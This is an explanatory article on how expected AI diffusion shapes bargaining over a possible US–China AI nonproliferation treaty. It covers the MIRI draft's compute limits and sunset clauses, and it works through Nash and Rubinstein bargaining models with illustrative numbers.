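# How expected AI diffusion changes bargaining over nonproliferation

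## What do states trade in an AI nonproliferation agreement?

Under an AI nonproliferation agreement, states would limit who may build, hold or pass on certain artificial intelligence capabilities. No such agreement exists yet. Proposals for one often start from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has about 190 parties. The parties without nuclear weapons gave up a possible future weapon by promising not to acquire one. In return, the recognised nuclear powers promised not to hand their weapons to anyone, and all parties affirmed that every party should share in the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

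AI proposals have the same two roles. An incumbent already has the restricted capability and would keep it under the agreement. A follower lacks the capability, and the other states ask it to accept a restriction. The United States and China are the obvious incumbents, because most work on the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given time) happens there. But China is behind the United States, by around seven months in the estimate used in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), so it would be the follower in a deal between the two and an incumbent in a global deal.

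So far, diplomacy between the United States and China has produced talks but no limits. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In late November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

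### What a rule could take hold of

Training a modern AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the numbers inside the model, known as parameters or weights. Governments could cap the computation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). They could forbid developers to publish weights, since anyone can download and run an open-weight model. They could refuse to export the chips or the machines that make them. Or they could regulate dangerous capabilities directly. Finke's examples include AI that can replicate itself without human help and AI that can carry out cyberattacks on its own above a certain level of skill.

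The last option addresses people's fears most directly, but it is the hardest to put into a treaty because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Computation is a rough proxy for a model's abilities, but inspectors can measure it. Chips are an attractive target for controls because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed for that production. Weights are files that nobody can recall once a developer has published them.

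### A draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted a possible version of such a deal, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence here means AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft is strict because MIRI's researchers think that building superintelligence with current methods would probably kill everyone. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

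The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each could veto decisions by the technical body that does the monitoring. Other states would join later. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could do as it has with the NPT. It is not a party to that treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors.

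The central limits concern training:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that much in about a week.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report the run beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from authorised exceptions. This ceiling lay slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025.
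- Further training of a model that predates the agreement may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

So that compliance with these limits can be checked, parties would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into declared, monitored facilities. They would also restrict some research. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists research on more efficient AI chips, methods for spreading training across distant sites, and new training techniques that would sharply raise a general model's abilities or cut the computation it needs.

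The draft would let people keep using existing models and let companies keep their chips and run permitted work on them. The technical body could also approve larger runs for things like medical technology or self-driving cars. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ ceiling, and the states that host these models would keep them. A latecomer could not legally train their equal, although it could download those with open weights. The draft therefore freezes an unequal position, as the NPT did. But the incumbents would also have to stop training above the ceiling, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks.

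The agreement has no end date. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, and a state could withdraw on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. During those twelve months it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards it would still face sanctions, sabotage or even military strikes if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest three conditions for lifting the limits: a years-long record of success in alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They think this could take decades. Only the Executive Council, by consensus, could change the treaty's articles, so a follower that signed would have to wait for Washington and Beijing to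 release it.

In the draft, the inducements for that follower, meaning anything that incumbents offer in return for accepting the restriction, are mostly forms of access. Only parties could lawfully own large AI chip clusters or make AI chips, and the technical body would normally approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to outsiders. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. An earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists benefit sharing and access to models over the internet among the incentives that might bring computing power under common oversight, and sanctions among the penalties.

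It is uncertain how much a follower would need in return for joining. Scher and colleagues expect most states to sign once they understand the danger, and a government that believes superintelligence could kill its population has a reason to want the limits whatever it receives. But they also write that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, will join only if the deal suits their security and economic interests, so those states will bargain over the terms.

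### Diffusion and end dates

Diffusion is the spread of a capability beyond its first holders. AI capabilities spread when developers release open-weight models, which others can copy, and when researchers publish their methods or let them leak. Spies can steal weights, and Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that security at AI projects was far too weak to stop a hostile state. Traders sell chips, smugglers take them where exporters will not, and a state that cannot buy them can build its own chip industry, as China has begun to do. A state can also repeat the research itself.

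That last channel gets easier to use every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three annually. If the trend held, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 1/81 as much in four years, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, barely above the draft's limit for unsupervised training. Largely for this reason, they would restrict research as well as training.

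Diffusion here includes a follower's independent research, because a follower deciding whether to sign cares mainly about when it will have the capability and much less about how it gets it. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which presents an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, counts only what flows from the leader to the follower as diffusion and treats the follower's own research separately. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a follower six months behind at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. That share follows from Gan's assumptions, and nobody has measured it.

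A sunset is a date or condition, fixed in advance, at which a restriction ends. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, was to run for fifteen years, with a possible five-year extension. Among AI proposals, the clearest case is Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario offered as a recommendation. As Gan describes the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

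Finke recommends something shorter, with a first phase of five years during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the phase by two years or let the agreement end. Finke considers a plain time limit easy to verify and well supported by precedent, but a poor indicator of whether the danger has passed. Developers who expected the limits to expire could also spend the final part of the term preparing to race. The MIRI draft has no sunset of this kind, because the conditions for lifting its limits are only non-binding suggestions in the commentary.

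The value of a sunset clause depends on whether incumbents or followers have been holding back. A supply restriction is a rule under which incumbents withhold a capability from followers, such as the draft's near-ban on selling AI chips to states outside the agreement. An abstention commitment is a follower's promise not to acquire, build or use a capability, even if it could. One example is the promise not to train above 10²⁴ FLOP.

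If a state learns to make good AI chips at home, other countries' refusal to sell it chips barely hurts it, so an offer to lift the export ban in five years is worth little to it. If the same state has promised not to train large models, keeping that promise is now a greater sacrifice, because it has the chips to train them, so the promise's expiry date matters a great deal.

### The claim

The claim to be tested is that expected diffusion gives followers leverage and makes it easier for incumbents to promise sunsets. A follower that expects to get the capability soon anyway has less reason to accept limits on it and can hold out for better terms. Incumbents give up little by promising sunsets, because they expect the limits to be pointless by the time they have to lift them. Both parts of the claim depend on the expected wait, which is how long a follower thinks diffusion will take to bring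 it the capability, and incumbents may disagree with that estimate.

No single paper seems to set out the whole argument, which joins bargaining theory (the study of how parties divide a gain when each can walk away) to models of technology races. Published work on AI agreements addresses parts of it. Gan covers the race and diffusion, and asks when two countries would both rather pause than keep racing, taking each side's payoffs as given. Finke covers end dates for limits on AI, and remarks that how such limits should end has received little attention.

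*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to discussing what one state would have to offer another to secure an agreement. It considers whether two unequal rivals would both enter an AI treaty. On plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might still sign. If it would not, the paper suggests that the laggard could offer concessions. This reverses the NPT pattern, because the state that is ahead would receive the concessions in return for giving up its lead.

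## How does expecting to get a capability anyway change the terms a state will accept?

Two states can both gain from an agreement and still fail to sign it, because each wants a larger share of the gain. Bargaining theory predicts that each state's share depends on what it would have without a deal. If AI capabilities are expected to spread, a state that is behind in AI would have more without a deal. How much this improves its terms depends on whether it would get the capability during the negotiations or only after it had left them.

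### Dividing a gain of 100

Suppose an agreement would create a total gain worth 100, which an incumbent and a follower can divide however they like by adjusting the inducements. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out four conditions that a reasonable division should meet. It should waste nothing and treat parties in identical positions identically. It should not depend on the units in which either party measures value, or change if options the parties would not have chosen disappear.

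Only one rule meets all four. Each party counts its gain from its disagreement payoff, which is what it receives while there is no deal, and the rule picks the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. If the follower's disagreement payoff is F and the incumbent's is I, the follower's share is

F + (100 − F − I) / 2.

Each party gets what it would have without a deal, plus half of what remains. If there is 100 to divide and neither would have anything without a deal, they split it 50–50. If the follower would have 30 and the incumbent nothing, they split the remaining 70 equally, and the follower ends up with 30 + 35 = 65.

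In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled the haggling that Nash's rule leaves out. Two parties take turns making offers for as long as they like, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by some factor below one, say 0.9. A party accepts an offer if it could do no better by refusing and making its own offer a round later. Call the proposer's share x. A party that refuses becomes the proposer and gets x a round later, which is worth 0.9x today. The current proposer must therefore offer 0.9x and keeps 1 − 0.9x. Setting this equal to x gives x = 1/1.9, or about 53 percent. Faster offers bring the factor closer to one, which shrinks the advantage of going first. With a factor of 0.99, the proposer gets just over 50 percent.

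*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that alternating offers lead to Nash's division as the loss from each delay becomes very small. In that limit, the more patient party gets a larger share. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a party that discounts the future at 5 percent a year gets two thirds of the gain when it bargains with one that discounts at 10 percent.

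An outside option, which a party can take only by leaving the talks for good, works differently. Economists often treated it as a disagreement payoff, which Binmore, Shaked and Sutton criticised in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). In their analysis, the option affects the deal only if the party would really take it. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains why with a house sale. The seller would accept anything above £50,000, the buyer would pay up to £70,000, and without a rival bid they would agree on £60,000. A rival bid of £59,000 does not help the seller, because nobody believes the seller would turn down £60,000 to take it. A rival bid above £60,000 is a credible threat, so the buyer has to match it, but need not beat it by more than a penny.

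The same alternative can therefore be worth very different amounts to a follower:

| Value of the follower's alternative | Follower's share if it must leave the talks to get it | Follower's share if it gets it while talks go on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |

If both parties have good outside options, they may not reach a deal. If a follower could get 60 without an agreement and an incumbent could get 50, they would need 110 between them to do as well with one, so an agreement worth only 100 in total would leave at least one of them worse off.

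In experiments with London School of Economics students who knew no bargaining theory, the outside option principle predicted deals better than the rule of splitting whatever exceeds the outside option. But governments bargain over more complicated things than sums of money, and the theory's predictions depend on the details of the bargaining procedure. In the survey by Binmore and colleagues, a party can walk out only after hearing and refusing an offer. If it can walk out as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as in a deal made quickly by telephone, several outcomes become possible. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with two possible buyers. If the buyers value the good at 100 and 60, the principle predicts a price of 60, but other equilibria of the same game support any price between 50 and 100. With three parties, Rubinstein's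 game can end in any division. A conference of thirty governments would be even harder to predict, so the figures in the table are best read as showing only which way an alternative shifts the terms.

### Which of the two is diffusion?

A party's alternative to a deal counts as its disagreement payoff only if the party can enjoy it and still return to negotiations. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, applies this test to a mining company that had promised to restore the topsoil on a farmer's land. Restoring it would cost the company $30,000, and the farmer would value it at $8,000. If the farmer can insist on restoration, treating it as the farmer's disagreement payoff implies that the company will pay $8,000 plus half of the remaining $22,000, or $19,000, to get out of it. But once the soil is restored, nothing is left to negotiate,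 so restoration is an outside option and the company need offer only $8,000. Under a contract for monthly coal deliveries, by contrast, the seller can keep collecting its profits while it negotiates a price for ending the contract, so those profits count as a disagreement payoff.

Diffusion usually looks more like the coal contract. While diplomats meet, a follower's laboratories keep working, foreign researchers keep publishing, and anyone can download the newest open-weight model. None of this requires a government to break off talks, so even a modest expectation of diffusion should improve the follower's terms, whereas an outside option of the same size would not.

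The capability can also arrive all at once. Muthoo gives the example of two firms bargaining over the returns from a new technology when an outsider invents a better one, which leaves them nothing to divide. The release of a strong open-weight model could do the same to talks about restricting the capability. A survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a formula for such cases. If an event with a yearly chance λ would end the talks and leave a party with b, and the party discounts the future at a rate r, its disagreement payoff includes λb/(λ + r). Suppose a release would be worth 45 to the follower and nothing to the incumbent, both expect one with a chance of about 20 percent a year, and both discount at 10 percent. The follower's disagreement payoff is then 0.2 × 45 / 0.3 = 30, which raises its share from 50 to 65 before any release.

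The exceptions depend on how the incumbents run the talks. If they insist that the follower freeze its large training runs until negotiations end, the follower can benefit from its own research only by walking out. That part of its alternative to a deal then becomes an outside option, which gives it no leverage if it is worth less than what is already on offer. An interim freeze can therefore help incumbents by weakening the follower's bargaining position as well as by preventing training runs.

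Suppose instead that the follower would lose access to chips by formally refusing, as it would under the MIRI draft, which bars chip sales to states outside the agreement. It could still buy chips while it kept negotiating, so its best course may be to neither sign nor refuse. The incumbents would then need a deadline after which they treat continued talks as a refusal.

### How much a follower needs in order to join

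Bargaining theory describes how parties divide a gain, but a follower also has a minimum, below which it is better off not signing. The following condition, for an abstention commitment with a sunset, is this reference's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

Let A be the value to the follower of having the capability from now on, r its yearly discount rate, D its expected wait in years if it stays outside, and S the number of years until the sunset. If it stays outside, it gets the capability after D years, which is worth A·e^(−rD) today. If it signs and keeps its promise, it gets the capability after S years, which is worth A·e^(−rS). When D is shorter than S, signing costs it the years in between, so it needs an inducement of at least

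A(e^(−rD) − e^(−rS)) − C − G.

Here C is the cost of staying outside, such as sanctions or lost trade, and G is the security the follower gains by joining. When D is longer than S, the follower gives up nothing by making the promise, since it would not have had the capability in those years anyway.

If A = 100 and r = 10 percent, the benefit is 10 a year forever. With a sunset after ten years, a follower that expects to wait two years gives up eight years of benefit, worth 80 undiscounted and about 45 in today's value. A follower that expects to wait fifteen years needs no inducement. The table shows the minimum inducement for other cases, with C and G at zero.

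| Expected wait outside | Sunset after 5 years | Sunset after 10 years | No sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 54 | 90 |
| 2 years | 21 | 45 | 82 |
| 5 years | 0 | 24 | 61 |
| 15 years | 0 | 0 | 22 |

Without a sunset, even a state that expects to wait fifteen years for the capability wants an inducement to sign, because it would be giving up the capability from year fifteen onward. The same state would sign without an inducement if the agreement ended after ten years. The incumbents can also reduce the required inducement by making the wait longer, which has a larger effect than an earlier sunset when the wait is short. With a two-year wait and a ten-year sunset, one more year of waiting cuts the inducement by about 8, while bringing the sunset forward by a year cuts it by about 4.

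Delay helps the follower. If talks last a year and the follower's wait for the capability shrinks from two years to one, the price of a ten-year promise rises from 45 to 54. The incumbents benefit from settling early, and a follower that knows this has a reason to delay.

The examples so far assume that the follower knows how long it would wait, but in reality it must guess how research, leaks and trade will affect the wait. In Gan's model, for instance, the wait depends on the follower's own research and on the fraction of its gap to the leader that leaked knowledge closes each month. Suppose a follower thinks a wait of two years and a wait of fifteen are equally likely. The average is eight and a half years, and a follower certain of that figure would ask for only 6. But the uncertain follower stands to lose 45 in one case and nothing in the other, so if it must decide now it needs about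 22.5. Uncertainty about diffusion can therefore make a state harder to satisfy even when its average forecast is reassuring.

The follower knows more about its own research programme than the incumbents do, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate its progress. Muthoo describes the same problem with a house whose quality only the seller knows. The buyer discounts the seller's praise, offers less, and may lose a good house at a price that would have suited them both. Delay can provide evidence in such cases, because a state that really is two years from the capability can hold out more comfortably than one that is bluffing. The incumbents may therefore learn something from watching it refuse, though this takes years.

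The illustration makes two simplifications that matter for AI. First, it treats the capability and its value as fixed. In two years, diffusion will probably bring a follower today's capability, but the frontier will have moved on by then. If the benefit comes from being ahead of rivals, A is smaller. Second, the illustration assumes that the follower would keep its promise. A government that planned to cheat would sign for much less.

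### Security that comes without signing

G, the security a follower gains by joining, is easy to overestimate because it should include only the security that depends on the follower's own signature. A government that believes advanced AI is dangerous may be glad that others limit it, but safety it would enjoy anyway gives it no reason to sign. Suppose that limits on AI are worth 30 to a follower with a two-year wait, and that 25 of this comes from restraint the United States and China would exercise in any case. G is then 5, and the follower's minimum inducement is 45 − 5 = 40. Counting the full 30 would wrongly put it at 15.

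Economists who study environmental treaties call this free riding. They usually consider a treaty stable if no member could do better by leaving and no outsider could do better by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this work. Without extra incentives, the early models typically produced stable agreements of two or three countries. A later result put the limit at four under common assumptions about costs and benefits, however many countries there are.

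A toy version shows where such small numbers come from. Suppose there are ten countries, each unit of effort by any of them benefits every country by 1, and making q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone makes 1 unit. Members of a group act in their joint interest, so each member of a group of k makes k units. If all ten join, each gets 100 − 50 = 50. But if one leaves, the other nine make nine units each, and the leaver gets 82 − 0.5 = 81.5. In a group of four, a member gets 14 by staying and 15.5 by leaving. In a group of three, a member gains nothing by leaving, since it gets 11.5 either way, and three remains the limit if there are a hundred countries. Groups stay this small because no third party can enforce the treaty. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) analyses two models, and in both, agreements of this kind achieve little when many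 countries share the resource.

A single capable state that refused to limit its AI could undo the protection for everybody, whereas each country's emissions add only a little to total pollution. Finke suggests that signatories could justify ending the agreement, under the treaty-law rule on fundamental changes of circumstances, if a non-signatory had a realistic chance of overtaking them. Finke also proposes a notice period of only four months for withdrawal, so that signatories can stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired enough chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

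A follower near the frontier therefore cannot count on a free ride, because its refusal might end the restraint it hoped to enjoy. For such a state, G is close to the full value of the limits if it believes the others would abandon them. Most governments are in the opposite position, because nobody would cancel a treaty between Washington and Beijing if a country with no large data centres stayed out. That country can enjoy the safety while remaining free to download and use whatever becomes available.

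The remedies in the environmental literature change the same terms of the condition. Side payments add to the inducement. Punishments raise C, as does losing trade that the treaty ties to membership. A clause that delays the treaty until enough states have ratified it raises G, because each ratification then matters more. In a worked example, Grabisch and colleagues found that charging a country for leaving can also make a larger coalition stable.

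### When the leader would rather race

The state that is ahead may need persuading too, because an agreement to stop would make it give up its lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which proposes devices on AI chips that can prove how the chips have been used, models the choice between an agreement and a race as a two-player game. Each player gets 1 if both keep to the agreement. In an unrestricted race, the winner gets U and the loser gets 0, unless the race ends in a catastrophe, in which case both get 0. The expected value of racing is therefore U × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × chance of winning, and a state prefers the agreement when this is less than 1.

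The paper's example sets U at 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent, so a state prefers the agreement if its chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74 percent. A state that valued resources in proportion to their amount might put U between 2 and 10, and one that cared little for further gains would put it near 1. The paper bases the risk of catastrophe on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

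The paper mainly uses the model to test whether a state already in an agreement would cheat. The same inequality applies to joining, except that the leader starts with a better chance of winning. The paper says a leader with an 80 percent chance might still sign, but with the example's own values it would not, since racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe at 17 percent, or if winning were worth 1.35, so the claim holds under slightly different assumptions.

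At the original values, the laggard would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08 to bring the leader into an agreement. The laggard would still do much better than by racing, which is worth only 0.27 to it, compared with 1 for an equal agreement. But 0.08 is enough only if the race is an outside option, meaning that the leader can race only by leaving the talks. In practice the leader keeps training models while its diplomats talk. If the race counts as a disagreement payoff, and the two sides can transfer value freely, Nash's rule gives the leader about 1.4 of the total of 2 and the laggard about 0.6.

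In this example, diffusion weakens the leader's bargaining position. If knowledge leaks to the laggard so quickly that the leader's chance of winning falls from 80 to 60 percent, racing is worth only 0.81 to the leader, which would then accept an equal agreement without concessions. Under Nash's rule, the leader's share would fall from 1.4 to about 1.1. Expected diffusion can therefore make a leader more willing to accept limits that bind both sides, unless the laggard has caught up so far that it expects to win.

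The model treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic because most states would prefer defeat to extinction, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than the model's figures imply. The result also depends on U, the value of winning. If U is 2 and the risk of catastrophe is still 10 percent, the leader would rather race whenever its chance of winning exceeds 56 percent.

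### What one state's restraint is worth

Incumbents that keep the capability and ask others to do without it must decide how much a follower's restraint is worth. Continuing the invented numbers, let B = 150 be the value to the incumbent of keeping the follower from ever having the capability, starting today. Suppose also that the harm the incumbent fears begins as soon as anyone outside the agreement has it. If this follower is the only one likely to get it, and would do so after two years, then a promise to abstain until year ten spares the incumbent eight years of harm. At a 10 percent discount rate, that is worth about 68. The follower needs at least 45, so a deal is possible, and splitting the difference evenly would set the inducement at about 56.

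Now suppose that another state or an open-weight release will spread the capability in year three whatever this follower does. The follower's promise then spares the incumbent one year of harm, worth about 12. The follower still needs 45 because it would be giving up the same eight years, so no inducement satisfies both.

A deal is still possible if the capability spreads only to the follower. If the follower's own research would give it the capability after one year, its price rises to 54, but the incumbent has another year of harm to avoid and will pay up to 80. Room for a deal disappears when the capability spreads to third parties, because that lowers what the incumbent will pay. Open publication raises the follower's price by shortening its wait, and lowers what the incumbent will pay by spreading the capability to everyone else.

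As a capability spreads, how quickly the incumbent loses interest in one state's restraint depends on the danger. If each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, persuading the only holder to abstain lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. Persuading one holder out of ten lowers it by about 4 points, and one out of thirty by half a point. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on AI that could match people at most intellectual work, the political scientist James Fearon expects the main danger to come from individuals and small groups with access to biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. The United States and China might both want to prevent that spread, but Fearon thinks the technology's peaceful uses would make it extremely hard for them to act on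 that shared interest. If Fearon is right, a single follower's promise not to build such systems does little for an incumbent unless the follower also keeps them from others. A state whose own companies publish open-weight models could ask for far more than its military importance alone would justify, because signing an agreement would slow the spread to everyone.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at about the same time. They think export controls have been too weak to prevent rough parity. If they are right, a major power that lags will soon catch up, and the incumbents know it. The incumbents would then find it hard to persuade that power to accept less by questioning its forecast.

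If others will have the capability in year three whatever the follower does, ending the agreement then keeps the value of the follower's promise to the incumbent at 12 and cuts the inducement the follower needs from 45 to about 8. A deal that was impossible with a ten-year term becomes possible with a three-year one, although it keeps the follower from having the capability for only one year.

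## When is a promised end date worth nothing?

An offer to lift a chip export ban in five years is worth little to a state that will soon make good chips at home. The sooner the follower expects to get the chips through diffusion, the less the offer is worth to it. What the incumbent gives up by making the offer depends on the same forecast.

### Putting a number on the promise

The previous section's joining condition used a fixed wait of D years. Here it is easier to assume that diffusion arrives at random, at a yearly rate q. The average wait is then 1/q years, which is ten years at q = 0.1 and two at q = 0.5. The chance that the follower still lacks the capability after t years is e^(−qt). The derivation below is this reference's own. It keeps the earlier invented numbers, A = 100 and r = 10 percent, so the capability brings the follower v = rA = 10 a year.

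Compare a permanent supply restriction with one that ends after S years. Until year S they are identical. From then on, a follower under the restriction with a sunset has the capability for certain, while a follower under the permanent one has it only if diffusion has arrived. The promise therefore makes a difference in year t only if diffusion has not arrived by then, which has a chance of e^(−qt). In that case it adds v, which is worth v·e^(−rt) today. Adding up all the years after S gives the value of the promise:

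∫ v·e^(−qt)·e^(−rt) dt, from S to infinity = v/(q + r) × e^(−(q + r)S)

Diffusion works like an extra discount rate, since q and r appear only as a sum. A follower that expects diffusion at a rate of 0.5 per year should value the promise as if it discounted the future at 60 percent a year instead of 10. Growth economists value inventions in the same way, discounting an invention's profits at the interest rate plus the chance that a better product will displace it.

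With a sunset after five years, the promise is worth 61 if diffusion never comes, 18 if q is 0.1, and under 1 if q is 0.5. If q is 0.1, the follower has a 61 percent chance of still lacking the capability in year five. If it still lacks the capability then, the release is worth only 10/(0.1 + 0.1) = 50, because the capability would probably have reached the follower later anyway. Multiplying 50 by the 61 percent chance and by a five-year discount factor of 0.61 gives about 18.

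| Diffusion rate (expected wait) | Lifted today | Lifted after 2 years | Lifted after 5 years | Lifted after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never arrives) | 100 | 82 | 61 | 37 |
| 0.1 (10 years) | 50 | 34 | 18 | 7 |
| 0.2 (5 years) | 33 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5 (2 years) | 17 | 5 | 0.8 | under 0.1 |

An earlier end date helps, but its benefit is limited. At a rate of 0.5, even lifting the restriction today is worth only 17 to the follower.

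The formula assumes that what the follower gets by diffusion is as good as what the incumbent withholds. If the diffused version instead gives only 70 percent of the yearly benefit, the five-year promise at a rate of 0.5 is worth about 19 rather than under 1, because the incumbent can still supply the missing 30 percent.

It also assumes that the follower knows the rate. If the follower thinks 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, the promise is worth the average of 18.4 and 0.8, or 9.6. If it were sure that the rate was 0.3, halfway between them, the promise would be worth only 3.4. A sunset partly insures the follower against slow diffusion, and that insurance is more useful when the follower is unsure of the rate.

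### Why the promise becomes credible as it loses its value

The incumbent gives up exclusive possession when it lifts the restriction. If exclusivity is worth w a year to it, and diffusion would end that exclusivity anyway, the incumbent loses w/(q + r) × e^(−(q + r)S) by promising to lift the restriction after S years. When w is 10, this loss equals the follower's gain, which is 61, 18 or under 1 depending on the diffusion rate.

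An incumbent that expects fast diffusion gives up little by promising a sunset, but under a supply restriction the follower also gains little. Faster diffusion shrinks both amounts in the same proportion. If exclusivity is worth 15 a year to the incumbent and access is worth 10 a year to the follower, the incumbent loses one and a half times what the follower gains, however fast diffusion is. As long as both sides expect the same rate, faster diffusion cannot turn a bad trade into a good one. The promise can help the two sides reach a deal only if the follower gains more from the capability than the incumbent loses by sharing it. That might happen if the follower wants it for hospitals and the incumbent has no strong military reason to hold it back.

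Fast diffusion also reduces the incumbent's temptation to break the promise. In year five, the incumbent gains from keeping the restriction only if the capability has not yet spread. At a diffusion rate of 0.5, the chance of that is 8 percent, and the incumbent would then gain 17. At a rate of 0.1, the chance is 61 percent and the gain is 50.

Now suppose that the incumbent would lose 30, through lost trust and retaliation, if it broke its promise. It would keep the promise only if 10/(q + 0.1) is below 30, which means a diffusion rate above about 0.23. At that rate a five-year promise is worth just under 6 to the follower. At slower rates the promise would be worth more if kept, but the incumbent would break it, so with these numbers no believable five-year promise is worth more than 6. The promise worth 18 becomes believable only if the incumbent would lose more than 50 by breaking it.

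Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, found the same pattern in treaties generally. Other scholars had noticed that states mostly comply with their agreements, even without enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that most treaties ask for only modest departures from what states would have done anyway, so states would gain little by cheating. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces.

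In their model, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who disagreed with them, blamed most breaches on unclear wording, weak administration and events outside governments' control. If the Chayeses were right, an incumbent might honour a promised end date out of habit, even to its own disadvantage. But a good record of compliance is weak evidence for this, because states rarely spend much effort negotiating treaties they expect to break.

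### When the follower is the one holding back

Sunsets can also apply to commitments to abstain. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, set end dates for limits on Iran's own uranium enrichment. Such a sunset restores the follower's own freedom, so its value moves in the opposite direction.

After year S, the release makes a difference only if diffusion has put the capability within reach, which by year t has a chance of 1 − e^(−qt). Adding up the years as before gives a value of

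A·e^(−rS) − v/(q + r) × e^(−(q + r)S).

The amount subtracted equals the value of the sunset under a supply restriction. The two values therefore always add up to A·e^(−rS), or 61 for a five-year term, and diffusion raises one by as much as it lowers the other. The next table also shows the inducement the follower needs to sign, leaving out sanctions and security benefits. Each figure is rounded separately.

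| Diffusion rate | Value of a 5-year sunset on a supply restriction | Value of a 5-year sunset on an abstention commitment | Inducement needed for 5 years of abstention | Inducement needed for permanent abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 53 | 13 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 60 | 24 | 83 |

Faster diffusion makes the sunset more valuable, which limits the inducement the follower needs to sign, but that inducement still rises. When the diffusion rate goes from 0.1 to 0.5, the inducement for a five-year promise triples, from 8 to 24.

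A promised end date is also more reliable for an abstention commitment than for a supply restriction. When a supply restriction ends, the incumbent still has to issue licences or ship chips, and it can stall. A follower released from an abstention commitment can go ahead without waiting for the incumbent, which has nothing left to withhold if the capability has spread through open-weight models and published research.

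A follower that closed down its own research to keep its promise may need time to rebuild it, which would make the end date worth less. At a rate of 0.5, two years of rebuilding cut the end date's value from 60 to about 49. As the date approaches, an incumbent can also threaten sanctions to get an extension, which would make the date less dependable than the formula assumes.

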